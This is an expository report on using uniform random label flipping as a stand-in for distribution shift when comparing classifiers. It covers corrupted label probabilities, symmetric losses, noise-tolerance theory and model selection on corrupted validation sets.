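# Uniform label corruption as a stand-in for distribution shift when comparing learning methods

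## What label corruption and distribution shift are

To test machine-learning methods with uniform label corruption, an experimenter gives a fixed share of a dataset's records a wrong label at random, trains each method on the result, and then measures accuracy on other records that have their original labels. Some researchers do this to find out how well a method works despite labelling mistakes. Others use it to compare methods when the training data differ from the data a model is later used on, because random flips are an easy way to create such a difference.

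In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, Lassance and De Bock (2026) proposed rules for dynamic selection, which means choosing which of several trained classifiers to use for each new case. Their first tests drew all the data from one source, so they didn't show how well the rules work when training and test data differ. To test this, they corrupted labels and called the corrupted setting "a context of distribution shift". Other researchers corrupt labels in much the same way but describe it differently.

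### One distribution, and departures from it

Each record in a classification problem has features (such as a patient's age, blood values and scan) and a class (ill or healthy). A classifier is a function that takes the features and returns a class. A record's label is the class somebody assigned to it, which can be wrong.

Researchers usually divide their labelled records into three parts. They train the classifier on the training set. They keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose between models or tune them. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of test records it labels correctly.

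The standard assumption is that the training, validation and test sets are independent draws from one joint distribution of features and labels. If that holds, validation accuracy is a fair guide for choosing a model, and test accuracy is a fair estimate of how the chosen model will do in use. Splitting a single dataset at random makes the three sets alike, so an ordinary benchmark score gives little information about what happens when the assumption fails.

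Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, give two simple examples of failure: a classifier trained on one hospital's records and used in another hospital, and one trained on colour images and applied to black-and-white ones. A distribution shift is any such difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in testing or use. More data from the first hospital will not remove the shift, because even a perfect model of that hospital would not be a model of the second.

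A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways. One can take the frequency of the features and multiply it by the probability of each label given the features, or take the frequency of each class and multiply it by the distribution of features within the class. The common names for shifts depend on which factor moves:

- **Covariate shift.** The features change in frequency and the relation of label to features stays the same. A bank that used to lend mostly to people over forty starts advertising to students. Its applicants are younger, but an applicant of a given age, income and debt is as likely to repay as before.
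- **Label shift.** The class frequencies change and the features within each class stay the same. More of a doctor's coughing patients have flu in January than in June, while flu itself looks no different.
- **Concept shift.** The probability of each label given the features changes. A certain rent for a two-room flat counts as expensive in one year and as a bargain ten years later, though the flat and the rent are the same.

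The terms vary between papers. *Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) uses "concept drift" for concept shift and "prior shift" for label shift. It also adds class-conditional shift, in which the features within a class change, as they would if flu acquired new symptoms. Real cases often combine several kinds of shift. A second hospital may well have different patients, a different scanner and doctors who diagnose differently.

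### Three ways for labels to be wrong

Label noise means errors in the labels. In uniform noise, every record has the same chance of a wrong label, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, whatever the record's features.

Class-dependent noise depends only on a record's true class. It could arise when someone labels crops from an aerial image. *A Robust Dynamic Classifier Selection Approach for Hyperspectral Images* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses part of an image of farmland in California's Salinas Valley, with six crop classes, including two kinds of broccoli field whose light spectra are very similar. Someone labelling the fields from those spectra would presumably confuse the two broccoli classes with each other much more often than with grapes.

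In instance-dependent noise, the probability of a labeling error depends on the record's features, as when annotators mislabel mainly blurred photographs. Nodet and colleagues describe a likely source in fraud detection, where a correct label takes expert forensic work, so experts label a small part of the data and hand-written rules label the rest. Each rule mislabels transactions it does not fit, so the errors depend on the transactions' features.

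Uniform noise is the easiest kind of label corruption to generate, because it requires a random number generator but no knowledge of how mistakes happen. This explains much of its popularity in experiments, and it is also the main reason to doubt that uniform noise resembles the mistakes people make.

### The procedure, step by step

The corruption level, ρ, is the proportion of labels that the experimenter replaces with wrong ones. An experiment like Lassance and De Bock's goes as follows.

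1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets. Lassance and De Bock used shares of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and drew 15 such splits for each of 15 datasets.
2. Choose ρ. They used 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Li and colleagues went up to 0.5 for the sake of clear illustrations, but thought levels up to 0.3 the ones of most practical interest.
3. Pick a share ρ of the training and validation records at random, and replace the label of each by another class, every other class being equally likely. Leave the features alone.
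4. Train and tune as if the labels were right. Lassance and De Bock fitted three kinds of tree-based classifier to the training set. They then used validation accuracy to tune the selection rules and to find the single best, the baseline that always uses the classifier with the highest validation accuracy.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set, with its original labels.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 records in four classes, A to D, split into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. With ρ = 0.05, 35 training labels change. If a class A record is chosen, its label becomes B, C or D with equal probability. Five per cent of 150 is 7.5, so 7 or 8 validation labels change, depending on rounding. The test labels do not change. Every method in the comparison then learns from 665 right labels and 35 wrong ones, with nothing marking the wrong ones.

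The last step matters more than it may seem. If the experimenter corrupted the test set too, at the same rate, all three parts would again come from one distribution. It would be a noisier distribution than the original, but there would be no shift. The shift comes from the contrast between corrupted labels in training and clean ones in testing. ("Clean" means only that the experimenter has left them alone. The original dataset may contain mistakes of its own.)

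A shift can also be built by mixing two distributions. Detavernier and De Bock invented a test distribution over three classes and four discrete features, then drew their training data from a mixture of it and a random distribution, which had a weight of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Mixing changes the distributions of both features and labels, but it requires the experimenter to know the test distribution, which in practice means generating the data. The weight sets only an upper limit on the shift, because the random distribution may be close to the test distribution or far from it, so they drew ten random distributions for each setting. Label flipping, by contrast, works on any labelled dataset, and ρ fixes how many labels are wrong.

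### Choices that papers often leave unstated

Two papers can both report results "at ρ = 0.1" but have changed their data in noticeably different ways, because they define ρ differently.

One choice is whether the new label may equal the old one. Li and colleagues rule this out by drawing the wrong label from the classes other than the true one. Lassance and De Bock write of "uniformly changing the labels" for a proportion ρ of the data, which could also describe drawing a fresh label from all the classes. The stricter reading is the more natural one because they refer to Li and colleagues for the technique. With K classes, a uniform draw from all of them returns the old label with probability 1/K, so the share of labels that end up wrong is ρ(K−1)/K rather than ρ.

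| Number of classes | Nominal ρ = 0.05 | Nominal ρ = 0.1 | Nominal ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
| 3 | 3.3% wrong | 6.7% wrong | 13.3% wrong |
| 10 | 4.5% wrong | 9% wrong | 18% wrong |

With two classes, the looser rule changes half as many labels. A benchmark that mixes two-class and ten-class datasets would then apply quite different amounts of corruption at the same ρ, and a reader could mistake the result for a difference between the datasets.

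An experimenter can change exactly a share ρ of the labels or change each label with probability ρ. The average number changed is the same. But with a separate draw for each label, the number of wrong labels among the 150 validation records in the example has a standard deviation of about 2.7 around its mean of 7.5, so one run may have 4 and the next 11. This variation hardly matters in a large training set. It adds noise to the comparison when a small validation set is used to choose between classifiers whose scores may differ by one or two records. An experimenter can also pool the 850 records and change 5 per cent of them, which fixes the total at 42 or 43, but the number in the validation set still varies by chance.

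Papers do not always make clear whether the noise rate is the total chance that a label flips or the chance that it flips to each other class. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, let a label flip to all other classes "with an equal probability" and call this probability the noise rate, which they set at 0.2 and 0.4. Taken literally, a rate of 0.2 for each of nine other classes would give a total probability of 1.8, which is impossible, so the rate must be the total chance that a label flips.

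The most consequential choice is which splits to corrupt. Lassance and De Bock corrupt the training and validation sets. Li and colleagues corrupt the training samples and have no separate validation set. They tune their method by cross-validation on the same samples (repeatedly training on some and checking on the rest), so wrong labels also enter the tuning. Fang and colleagues corrupt only the training set and draw their validation data from the test distribution. In their handwritten-digit experiments, the validation data are two clean examples of each test digit, and their method relies on these to work out how the training data differ from the test data.

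In Fang and colleagues' set-up, the learner has a small supply of labels it can trust, whereas in Lassance and De Bock's it has none until the experiment is over, so anyone choosing the best model must rely on corrupted labels. Because the learner faces a different problem in each set-up, their accuracies are not comparable, even at the same ρ.

### Does label noise count as distribution shift?

Li and colleagues call their label corruption "label error" or "label noise". They treat a wrong label as a source of imprecision in the model that learns from it, and their argument does not rely on a shift between training and use. Lassance and De Bock use the same technique, also apply it to a validation set, and present it as distribution shift.

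Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) distinguish label corruption from distribution shift in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They compared 19 methods on six image datasets under three shifts. In the first, an attribute such as colour is correlated with the label in training but not in testing. In the second, some values of an attribute are rare in training, and in the third, some values are missing from training altogether. They treat label noise separately, as one of "two additional conditions". The other is dataset size, which is not a distribution shift.

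This placement follows from Wiles and colleagues' definition of distribution shift, in which the frequencies of attributes, including the label, change between training and testing, while the process that produces an image from its attributes stays fixed. Flipping labels changes that process. For example, one of their datasets consists of coloured hearts, squares and ellipses. After corruption, some squares would be labelled "heart", which no change in the frequencies of colours and shapes could cause.

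Fang and colleagues, by contrast, count label noise as distribution shift, which they define as any difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data. They study importance weighting, which weights each training record by the ratio of its probability in testing to its probability in training, so that the weighted data stand in for a sample from the test distribution. They give label noise and changes in class frequencies as examples of "genuine" shift, as distinct from cases where the training data merely lack some part of the test data. In those cases the ratio is constant over the training records, but with label noise it varies and the method has to estimate it. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) had already used label noise as one of two representative types of shift.

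Work on learning from unreliable labels often takes the same view. Nodet and colleagues use "distribution shifts" as a collective name for mislabelling and changes in the data, and they treat label noise as a case of concept drift. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) uses the terms of domain adaptation, the study of transferring a model from one setting to another. It calls the noisy data the source and the clean data the target, and the features have the same distribution in both.

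On the broad definition, Lassance and De Bock are right. Flipping labels in training and testing on clean ones changes the joint distribution, and it is a concept shift because the features stay the same while the probability of each label given the features changes. Wiles and colleagues use a narrower definition and are also consistent. The choice of term still matters in practice, because a reader who sees that a method did well "under distribution shift" is likely to think of the second hospital, where the patients and the equipment differ. Random flips reproduce neither difference. They are also an unusual kind of concept shift. In the rent example, a classifier that learned the old prices perfectly gives wrong answers today, whereas in the example of the 1,000 records, a classifier that managed to ignore the 35 flipped labels and learn from the other 665 would lose almost no accuracy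 on the test set.

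## The shift that uniform flipping produces in theory

Random flips weaken the link between features and labels, but up to a certain corruption level they do not change any record's most likely class. A classifier can therefore learn from the 665 correct labels in the example of 1,000 records, even though nothing marks the other 35 as wrong. A short calculation gives the new label probabilities, which determine the size and kind of the shift.

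### The corrupted label probabilities

Take all records with one particular set of features, and let p_k be the probability that such a record has class k before corruption. After corruption, a record can have label k for either of two reasons. It may have had label k all along and escaped flipping, which has probability (1 − ρ)p_k. Or it had another label and the experimenter changed it to k, one of K − 1 equally likely choices, which has probability (1 − p_k)ρ/(K − 1). The sum is

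new p_k = ρ/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · p_k

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula. The multiplier 1 − ρK/(K − 1) recurs throughout the theory, so this report calls it s, for the signal that remains. The formula then becomes new p_k = s·p_k + (1 − s)/K, a mixture of the old probabilities and a uniform distribution over the K classes.

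For example, suppose there are four classes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for some set of features. At ρ = 0.05, s is 0.933, and the probabilities become about 0.577, 0.297, 0.110 and 0.017, each slightly closer to one quarter.

Uniform flipping leaves the features unchanged, so there is no covariate shift. It multiplies the difference between any two classes' probabilities by s, whatever the features. While ρ is below (K − 1)/K, s is positive and the classes keep their order, so the most likely class stays the same. At ρ = (K − 1)/K, all labels are equally likely for every record, and a learner can get nothing from them. Above that level, the order reverses and the most likely class becomes the least likely.

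| Classes | s at ρ = 0.05 | s at ρ = 0.1 | s at ρ = 0.2 | s at ρ = 0.5 | Limit on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

The limit rises with the number of classes because the wrong labels are spread over more classes. With ten classes and ρ = 0.8, a fifth of the records from a clear-cut class keep their label, but each wrong label accounts for less than a tenth of them.

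Lassance and De Bock used values of ρ up to 0.2, so s was at least 0.6 for any number of classes. The best possible prediction was therefore the same in all their experiments, with or without corruption. If a method lost accuracy, it was because it learned that prediction less well from the corrupted data.

### How far the distribution moves

A common measure of how much two distributions differ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For label probabilities, it is half the sum of the absolute differences. Flipping doesn't change the feature frequencies, so the distance between the training and test joint distributions of features and labels is the distance between the old and new label probabilities, averaged over the features.

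Under the mixture formula, uniform flipping moves the label probabilities for given features a fraction 1 − s of the way to the uniform distribution. If the features determine the class, one label has probability 1 and the distribution is at distance (K − 1)/K from uniform, so the shift is (1 − s)(K − 1)/K, which equals ρ. If the features leave some doubt about the class, the original probabilities are closer to uniform and the shift is smaller than ρ.

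Some of the flips cancel out in this case. Suppose that out of 100 patients with the same features, 80 are ill and 20 are healthy. At ρ = 0.1, flipping relabels about 8 of the ill patients as healthy and 2 of the healthy patients as ill. Ten labels are wrong, but the share labelled ill falls only from 80 to 74 per cent, a distance of 0.06. If 50 were ill and 50 healthy, the flips would cancel completely and there would be no shift, though a tenth of the labels would still be wrong.

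So ρ fixes the number of wrong labels but only sets an upper limit on the shift. Label flipping shares this property with the mixtures of Detavernier and De Bock because it is itself a mixture of the original distribution and one in which labels are purely random. When an experimenter applies ρ = 0.1 to fifteen datasets, those with clear-cut classes shift more than those with overlapping classes, so an average over the fifteen combines shifts of different sizes.

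### Class frequencies

Averaging the formula over all features gives the same formula for class frequencies, so these also move towards equality. In the part of the Salinas farmland image that Li and colleagues used, the largest of the six classes is grapes, with a share of 0.36, and the smallest is a kind of lettuce, with 0.04. At ρ = 0.5, s is 0.4 and the constant term is 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the share of grapes becomes 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.244 and that of the lettuce becomes 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.116. Grapes were nine times as common as the lettuce before corruption and are about twice as common after it.

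Uniform flipping changes the distribution of features within each labelled class, so it does not produce label shift, which requires those distributions to stay the same. Half of the true lettuce records keep their label, and these make up 0.02 of the whole dataset. Records from the five other classes that are given the lettuce label make up another 0.096. Only about 17 per cent of the records labelled as this lettuce are therefore correct, against 74 per cent of those labelled as grapes. Li and colleagues plotted the distribution of the features within each labelled class. At ρ = 0.5, the distribution for this lettuce had changed a great deal, while most others had become flatter but kept their shape.

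Even at a moderate ρ = 0.2, more than half of the records labelled as this lettuce belong to other crops. A standard correction for label shift, which reweights the classes to match their test frequencies, would reduce the lettuce's share from about 0.07 to 0.04 but would not change the proportion of mislabelled records within the class.

### Small samples and memorised labels

The formula describes probabilities, which a learner must estimate from a limited number of records. Corruption shrinks the differences between classes by the factor s without shrinking the sampling error in those estimates, so the learner needs roughly 1/s² times as many records to detect a difference as reliably as before. For two classes, that is 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.1 and 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2.

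For example, a decision tree sorts records into groups called leaves and predicts the majority label of each leaf. Suppose that the true label of every training record in a leaf is "ill" and ρ = 0.2. If the leaf holds one record, the prediction is wrong with probability 0.2. With five records, the prediction is wrong only if three or more labels flip, which has a probability of 0.058. With 25 records, the probability of a wrong prediction is about 0.0004. Corruption therefore does more harm to methods that base each prediction on few records, even though the best prediction is the same for all methods.

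Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, calculated how much label noise increases the error of the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new record the majority label among the k most similar training records. With two classes and uniform noise, the part of the error due to sampling variance grows by a factor of (1 − 2ρ)⁻², or 1/s². The part due to using neighbours with slightly different features stays the same, so it is best to use more neighbours when labels are noisy. With five features, ρ = 0.1 and k adjusted for the noise, the gap between the rule's error and the lowest possible error grows by only 22 per cent. As the amount of training data grows without limit, the gap shrinks to zero, as long as ρ is below one half and k grows at a suitable rate.

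More data do not help a learner that memorises labels. The extreme case is the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, which copies the label of the most similar record. If the features determine the class, that record almost always belongs to the same class as the test record in a large dataset, but its label is wrong with probability ρ. The error on clean test labels therefore tends to ρ, not zero. A decision tree grown until every leaf holds one record has the same weakness.

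Large neural networks can memorise labels as well. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, on small photographs whose labels they had flipped uniformly. Its test accuracy fell steadily as the noise rose. They also trained a simple linear classifier on the same corrupted labels, using features from networks that had never seen those labels, and its accuracy hardly changed until the noise became very high. The results differed because the linear classifier had less freedom to fit individual labels.

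### Restricted models and the choice of loss

Uniform flipping can harm even a method with little flexibility. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. It estimates the centres, the spread and the class frequencies, and draws a straight boundary from them. After flipping, each labelled class is a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, so the assumption is false. Cannings and colleagues proved that the boundary keeps the right direction but is generally in the wrong place, however large the dataset, unless the two classes are equally common.

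In one of their examples, nine tenths of the records belong to one class, the class centres are two standard deviations apart and ρ is 0.3. The lowest possible error is 7.0 per cent, and their formula gives linear discriminant analysis a limiting error of about 8.6 per cent. The method recognises only about 15.5 per cent of the rare class, whereas the best rule recognises 46 per cent, but the overall errors are close because that class is small. Without corruption, linear discriminant analysis would be the ideal method for these data. Its poorer result at ρ = 0.3 would therefore have more to do with its assumptions about labels than with its ability to handle new data.

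The trouble arises from combining a restricted model with the quantity that the method optimises. Most learners minimise the average of a loss function, a penalty for each record that depends on the prediction and the label. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a method noise tolerant if it reaches the same accuracy on clean data whether it learned from clean or noisy labels. They showed that minimising the simplest loss, 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, is noise tolerant. Learning theorists have studied uniform noise since Angluin and Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988).

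Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a general condition for any number of classes. They call a loss symmetric if, for every possible prediction, the losses for the K possible labels add up to the same constant C. Under uniform flipping, a record keeps its true label with probability 1 − ρ and gets each wrong label with probability ρ/(K − 1). If the loss with the true label is L, symmetry means that the losses with the wrong labels add up to C − L. The expected loss after corruption is then

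(1 − ρ)L + ρ(C − L)/(K − 1) = ρC/(K − 1) + sL

Corruption therefore multiplies every model's average loss by s, the same factor as before, and adds the same constant to each. As long as s is positive, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss on corrupted ones. This holds for any set of candidate models and any data distribution. The 0–1 loss is symmetric with C = K − 1, so the argument also covers error rates measured on corrupted labels.

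Common losses do not meet the condition. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. With two classes, the losses for the two labels add up to 1.39 if the model predicts 0.5 for each, and to 4.62 if it predicts 0.99 and 0.01. A flipped label therefore raises the loss far more when the prediction is confident, and the model with the lowest loss may be one that gets fewer answers right but incurs less of this extra loss.

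The penalty is harsher in boosting, which builds a classifier from many simple ones, giving more weight at each step to the records that earlier ones got wrong. Its usual loss grows exponentially, so a record with a score of 3 in favour of its true class has a loss of 0.05 if its label is right and 20 if the label has flipped. A few flipped records can therefore dominate the rest of training. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) gives counterexamples in which minimising this loss, or the losses behind logistic regression and support vector machines, fails under uniform noise. Long and Servedio (2010) also studied boosting under uniform noise.

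Cannings and colleagues nevertheless proved that, under certain conditions, a support vector machine trained on noisy labels has the same guaranteed rate of improvement with more data as one trained on clean labels. This is compatible with the counterexamples because they depend on restricted models, such as those whose boundary must be a single straight line, while the support vector machines in the proof can have very flexible boundaries. If a model can take any value at each point, minimising any of these losses gives the right class, because flipping has not changed the most likely label at that point.

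Symmetric losses can be difficult to train with. Mean absolute error, which amounts to 1 minus the probability given to the label, is symmetric and tolerates uniform noise, but networks trained with it learn slowly and often underfit, because records that the network gets badly wrong hardly influence the training. Convex losses have no false minima, as a function of the model's scores, in which training could get stuck. However, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) proves that, apart from scaling and constants, only one convex symmetric loss treats all classes alike and never penalises a higher score for the labelled class. That loss is the average score over all classes minus the score of the labelled class. It has no lower bound, so a network can keep reducing it just by inflating its scores. The paper combines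 it with mean absolute error as a compromise.

An experimenter who compares learning methods under label corruption is therefore partly comparing their loss functions. Two methods may handle a new hospital's patients equally well and still differ at ρ = 0.2 because only one of them minimises a nearly symmetric loss.

### Noisy labels as a transfer problem

A model that learns from corrupted labels and predicts clean ones transfers what it learned from one distribution to another. For two classes, Cannings and colleagues relate performance on the two distributions through excess error, the difference between a classifier's error and the lowest possible error. Under uniform noise that flips each label with probability ρ, a classifier's excess error on clean labels equals its excess error on corrupted labels divided by 1 − 2ρ. When ρ = 0.2, a classifier within 1 percentage point of the best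 at predicting corrupted labels is within 1.7 points of the best at predicting clean ones.

They extend this to errors that depend on the features and the class. The best prediction stays the same if, at each point, the two classes' error probabilities add up to less than 1 and do not differ too much. The permitted difference shrinks as the classes get closer to equally likely.

Zhu and colleagues define relative signal strength for any number of classes. Given a record's features, they take the most likely noisy label, compute its lead over each other class in the noisy distribution, and divide each lead by the corresponding lead in the clean distribution. The smallest ratio is the relative signal strength. For instance, if the true class is certain and has a noisy probability of 0.6, and the other two classes have 0.3 and 0.1, the smallest noisy lead is 0.3 and the clean lead is 1, so the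 strength is 0.3. If the most likely noisy label is not the true class, the strength is zero. Uniform flipping shrinks every lead by the same factor, so the strength is s everywhere.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the excess error of any method that has only noisy labels and no further assumptions. If a share ε of records has a signal strength of κ or less, the worst-case excess error is at least ε(K − 1)/K plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of training records. Only the second term shrinks with more data. Zhu and colleagues also proved that a learner comes close to this limit if it ignores the noise and picks the model with the fewest errors on the noisy labels, provided that the set of models is not too complex and contains the best one. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) gives a similar result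 for two classes, with a lower limit on the error proportional to the noise level.

For uniform corruption below the limit on ρ, choosing κ just under s makes ε zero. This eliminates the part of the error that more data cannot remove, so the only remaining effect is that learning needs about 1/s² times as many records.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that this property is rare. For the best prediction to stay the same for every possible clean distribution, the wrong labels at each point must all be equally likely, and the right label must be more likely than any of them. The overall chance of an error may vary from point to point. If some wrong labels are more likely than others, the best prediction can change when the top classes have similar probabilities. Suppose that three classes have probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 and that a tenth of the records in the first class get the label of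 the second. The probabilities become 0.324, 0.376 and 0.30, so the best prediction changes from the first class to the second.

This makes uniform corruption different from shifts like the change in rents, which alter the right answer for some records. An experiment with uniform flips can therefore compare how well methods learn from a weaker signal, but not how well they handle such a change.

### Where the errors fall

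If label errors cluster, their number does not reliably indicate how much harm they do. Suppose there are two classes, the features determine the class, and ρ is 0.1. Uniform errors do not change the best prediction anywhere. But if all the errors are spread evenly across one region that holds just under a fifth of the records, slightly more than half of the labels there are wrong, and the wrong class is the more likely label throughout the region. A learner with unlimited data would then be wrong on almost 20 per cent of the clean test records.

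Oyen and colleagues argue that the most harmful errors lie far from the true boundary between classes, where the right answer was clear until a cluster of flipped labels created a new boundary. A wrong decision close to the true boundary adds little to the error because the classes are almost equally likely there.

The test used artificial data with two features and up to ten classes, 100 training records per class, and a small neural network. Under uniform noise, accuracy on clean labels stayed high until the noise was close to the theoretical limit, then collapsed. When each class's errors all went to one other class, accuracy collapsed at a noise level of 0.5 regardless of the number of classes, because the wrong labels were no longer spread across the other classes. When records far from the class boundary were the most likely to be mislabeled, accuracy was already significantly lower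 at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2.

Oyen and colleagues conclude that the placement of errors affects accuracy more than their number, but their results on real photographs give this only limited support. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, they compared errors that depend only on the class with errors concentrated on pictures that look unlike the wrong class. In one setting, where wrong labels could go to five other classes, an ordinary network scored 80.8 per cent with class-dependent errors and 78.7 per cent with feature-dependent ones at a noise level of 0.2. At 0.4 the scores were 66.9 and 63.7 per cent. Doubling the noise therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 or 15 points, while changing its placement lowered it by 2 or 3. In their supplement, they also report that on artificial data with five features, the effect of placement seemed to diminish as the number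 of classes grew.

The results on photographs may understate the effect, because the real boundaries between the classes are unknown and Oyen and colleagues had to estimate them from visual similarity. In theory, uniform noise is still an optimistic choice, because it can never make the wrong class the more likely label in any region.

Some placements of label noise can even help. Cannings and colleagues describe a case in which annotators tend to give an ambiguous record the label of the class it more closely resembles, even when it belongs to the other class. Near the boundary, the noisy labels then agree with the best prediction more often than the true labels do. For one such setting with five features, they calculated that the nearest-neighbour rule's excess error would eventually be 8 per cent lower with noisy labels than with clean ones.

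### The theoretical limit and the observed collapse

In practice, accuracy can collapse at values of ρ well below the theoretical limit. Li and colleagues raised ρ beyond 0.5 on three datasets: the Salinas image; HYDICE Urban, an image of an urban area; and GRSS2013, which combines an image of a university campus in Houston and its surroundings with laser measurements of height. Their naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate the distribution of each feature separately within each class, lost little accuracy up to a ρ of about 0.5. The accuracy of the classifiers based on spatial features then dropped suddenly at around 0.7 on all three datasets, as did that of the selection rules built on such classifiers.

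| Dataset | Classes | Training records | Records in smallest class | Limit on ρ | s at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDICE Urban | 5 | 1,013 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Salinas | 6 | 550 | 23 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| GRSS2013 | 15 | 1,503 | 33 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

Other methods failed earlier. On the two datasets with five and six classes, the k-nearest-neighbour rule and a method that fuses features with a graph dropped sharply in accuracy at ρ = 0.6. Support vector machines lost accuracy almost linearly from the start.

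The small training sets probably explain most of the gap between the limit and the collapse. At ρ = 0.7 on the Salinas data, s is 0.16, so a learner would need about 39 times as many records to be as reliable as it would be without corruption. For HYDICE Urban the factor is 64. For GRSS2013, which has fifteen classes, it is only 16, but this does not necessarily mean a later collapse, because any of the fourteen other classes can overtake the true one by chance.

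The results beyond the limit also fit the formula. At ρ = 0.9, the accuracy of the naive Bayes classifier based on light spectra was near zero, which is worse than guessing. With six classes at that level, a record from a clear-cut class keeps its label with probability 0.1 and gets each wrong label with probability 0.18, so a classifier that learns this pattern well will avoid the true class. With fifteen classes, ρ = 0.9 is still below the limit. The true label is the most likely one, with probability 0.1 against 0.064 for each wrong label, but a learner would need almost 800 times as many records to make full use of the difference.

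Accuracy does collapse close to the limit when data are plentiful or the problem is simple. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and its accuracy stayed near its original level until ρ approached 0.9, the limit for ten classes. Oyen and colleagues also saw accuracy collapse near the limit with only 100 records per class, but their data had two features, whereas the spectral classifiers of Li and colleagues had to learn from 50.

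## Choosing models on a corrupted validation set

Flipping training labels tests how well a method learns from a weaker signal, while flipping validation labels tests how well it chooses between models using scores that contain errors. A method may be good at only one of these. Lassance and De Bock corrupted both sets, so their experiments test both abilities at once.

### Accuracy on corrupted labels

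Take a trained classifier with accuracy A on clean labels, and flip the labels of validation records it has never seen. Its prediction can match a corrupted label in two ways. Either the prediction was right and the label escaped flipping, which has probability A(1 − ρ), or the prediction was wrong and the label happened to flip to the predicted class, which has probability (1 − A)ρ/(K − 1). The sum is

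expected accuracy on corrupted labels = ρ/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · A

The multiplier of A is s, the same factor by which flipping shrinks the differences between class probabilities. The formula holds whatever mistakes a classifier makes. As long as s is positive, a classifier with higher clean accuracy also has a higher expected score on the corrupted labels, but the gaps between classifiers are smaller. With two classes and ρ = 0.2, s is 0.6, so classifiers with clean accuracies of 90 and 85 per cent have expected scores of 74 and 71 per cent.

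As in training, the sampling error does not shrink along with the gap. When two classifiers disagree about a record with two possible classes, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label has flipped. Detecting the smaller gap with the same reliability therefore takes 1/s² times as many validation records, about 2.8 times in this example.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general result for class-dependent noise. They assume that some classifier is always right, and that records of each class keep their correct label more often than they get any particular wrong one. Under these assumptions, the perfect classifier also has the highest accuracy on noisy labels, and a classifier's accuracy on clean labels approaches 100% as its accuracy on noisy labels approaches that maximum.

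Their theorem covers the top of the ranking and does not guarantee the order of two imperfect classifiers. Suppose two classes are equally common, and 40 per cent of the labels in class 1 are wrong but none in class 2. One classifier gets 20 per cent of class 1 wrong and makes no other mistakes, so its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. Another gets 10 per cent of class 2 wrong and makes no other mistakes, so its clean accuracy is 95 per cent. On the noisy labels they score 78 and 75 per cent, which puts the worse classifier ahead. Uniform flipping rules this out because every mistake lowers the expected score by the same amount.

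Chen and colleagues also bounded the sampling error. With 1,000 noisy validation records, there is a 99 per cent chance that a classifier's measured accuracy is at most 4.8 percentage points above its true accuracy on noisy labels. This bound, which they call "very tight", is loose for choosing between models a point or two apart, and with 115 records it grows to 14 points. It also applies to a single classifier fixed in advance, whereas the highest scorer among many candidates tends to have benefited from chance.

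### Metrics that keep the order and metrics that may not

Balanced error and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) also have this property. Balanced error is the average of the error rates in the two classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive record a higher score than a random negative one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues call both measures "corruption-immune" in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). A learner can optimise them on corrupted labels without knowing how many labels are wrong, even if labels are wrong more often in one class than in the other. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) also finds that balanced error tolerates class-dependent noise, while ordinary error does not. In the example above, the balanced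 errors on the noisy labels are 21 and 18 per cent, which is the right order.

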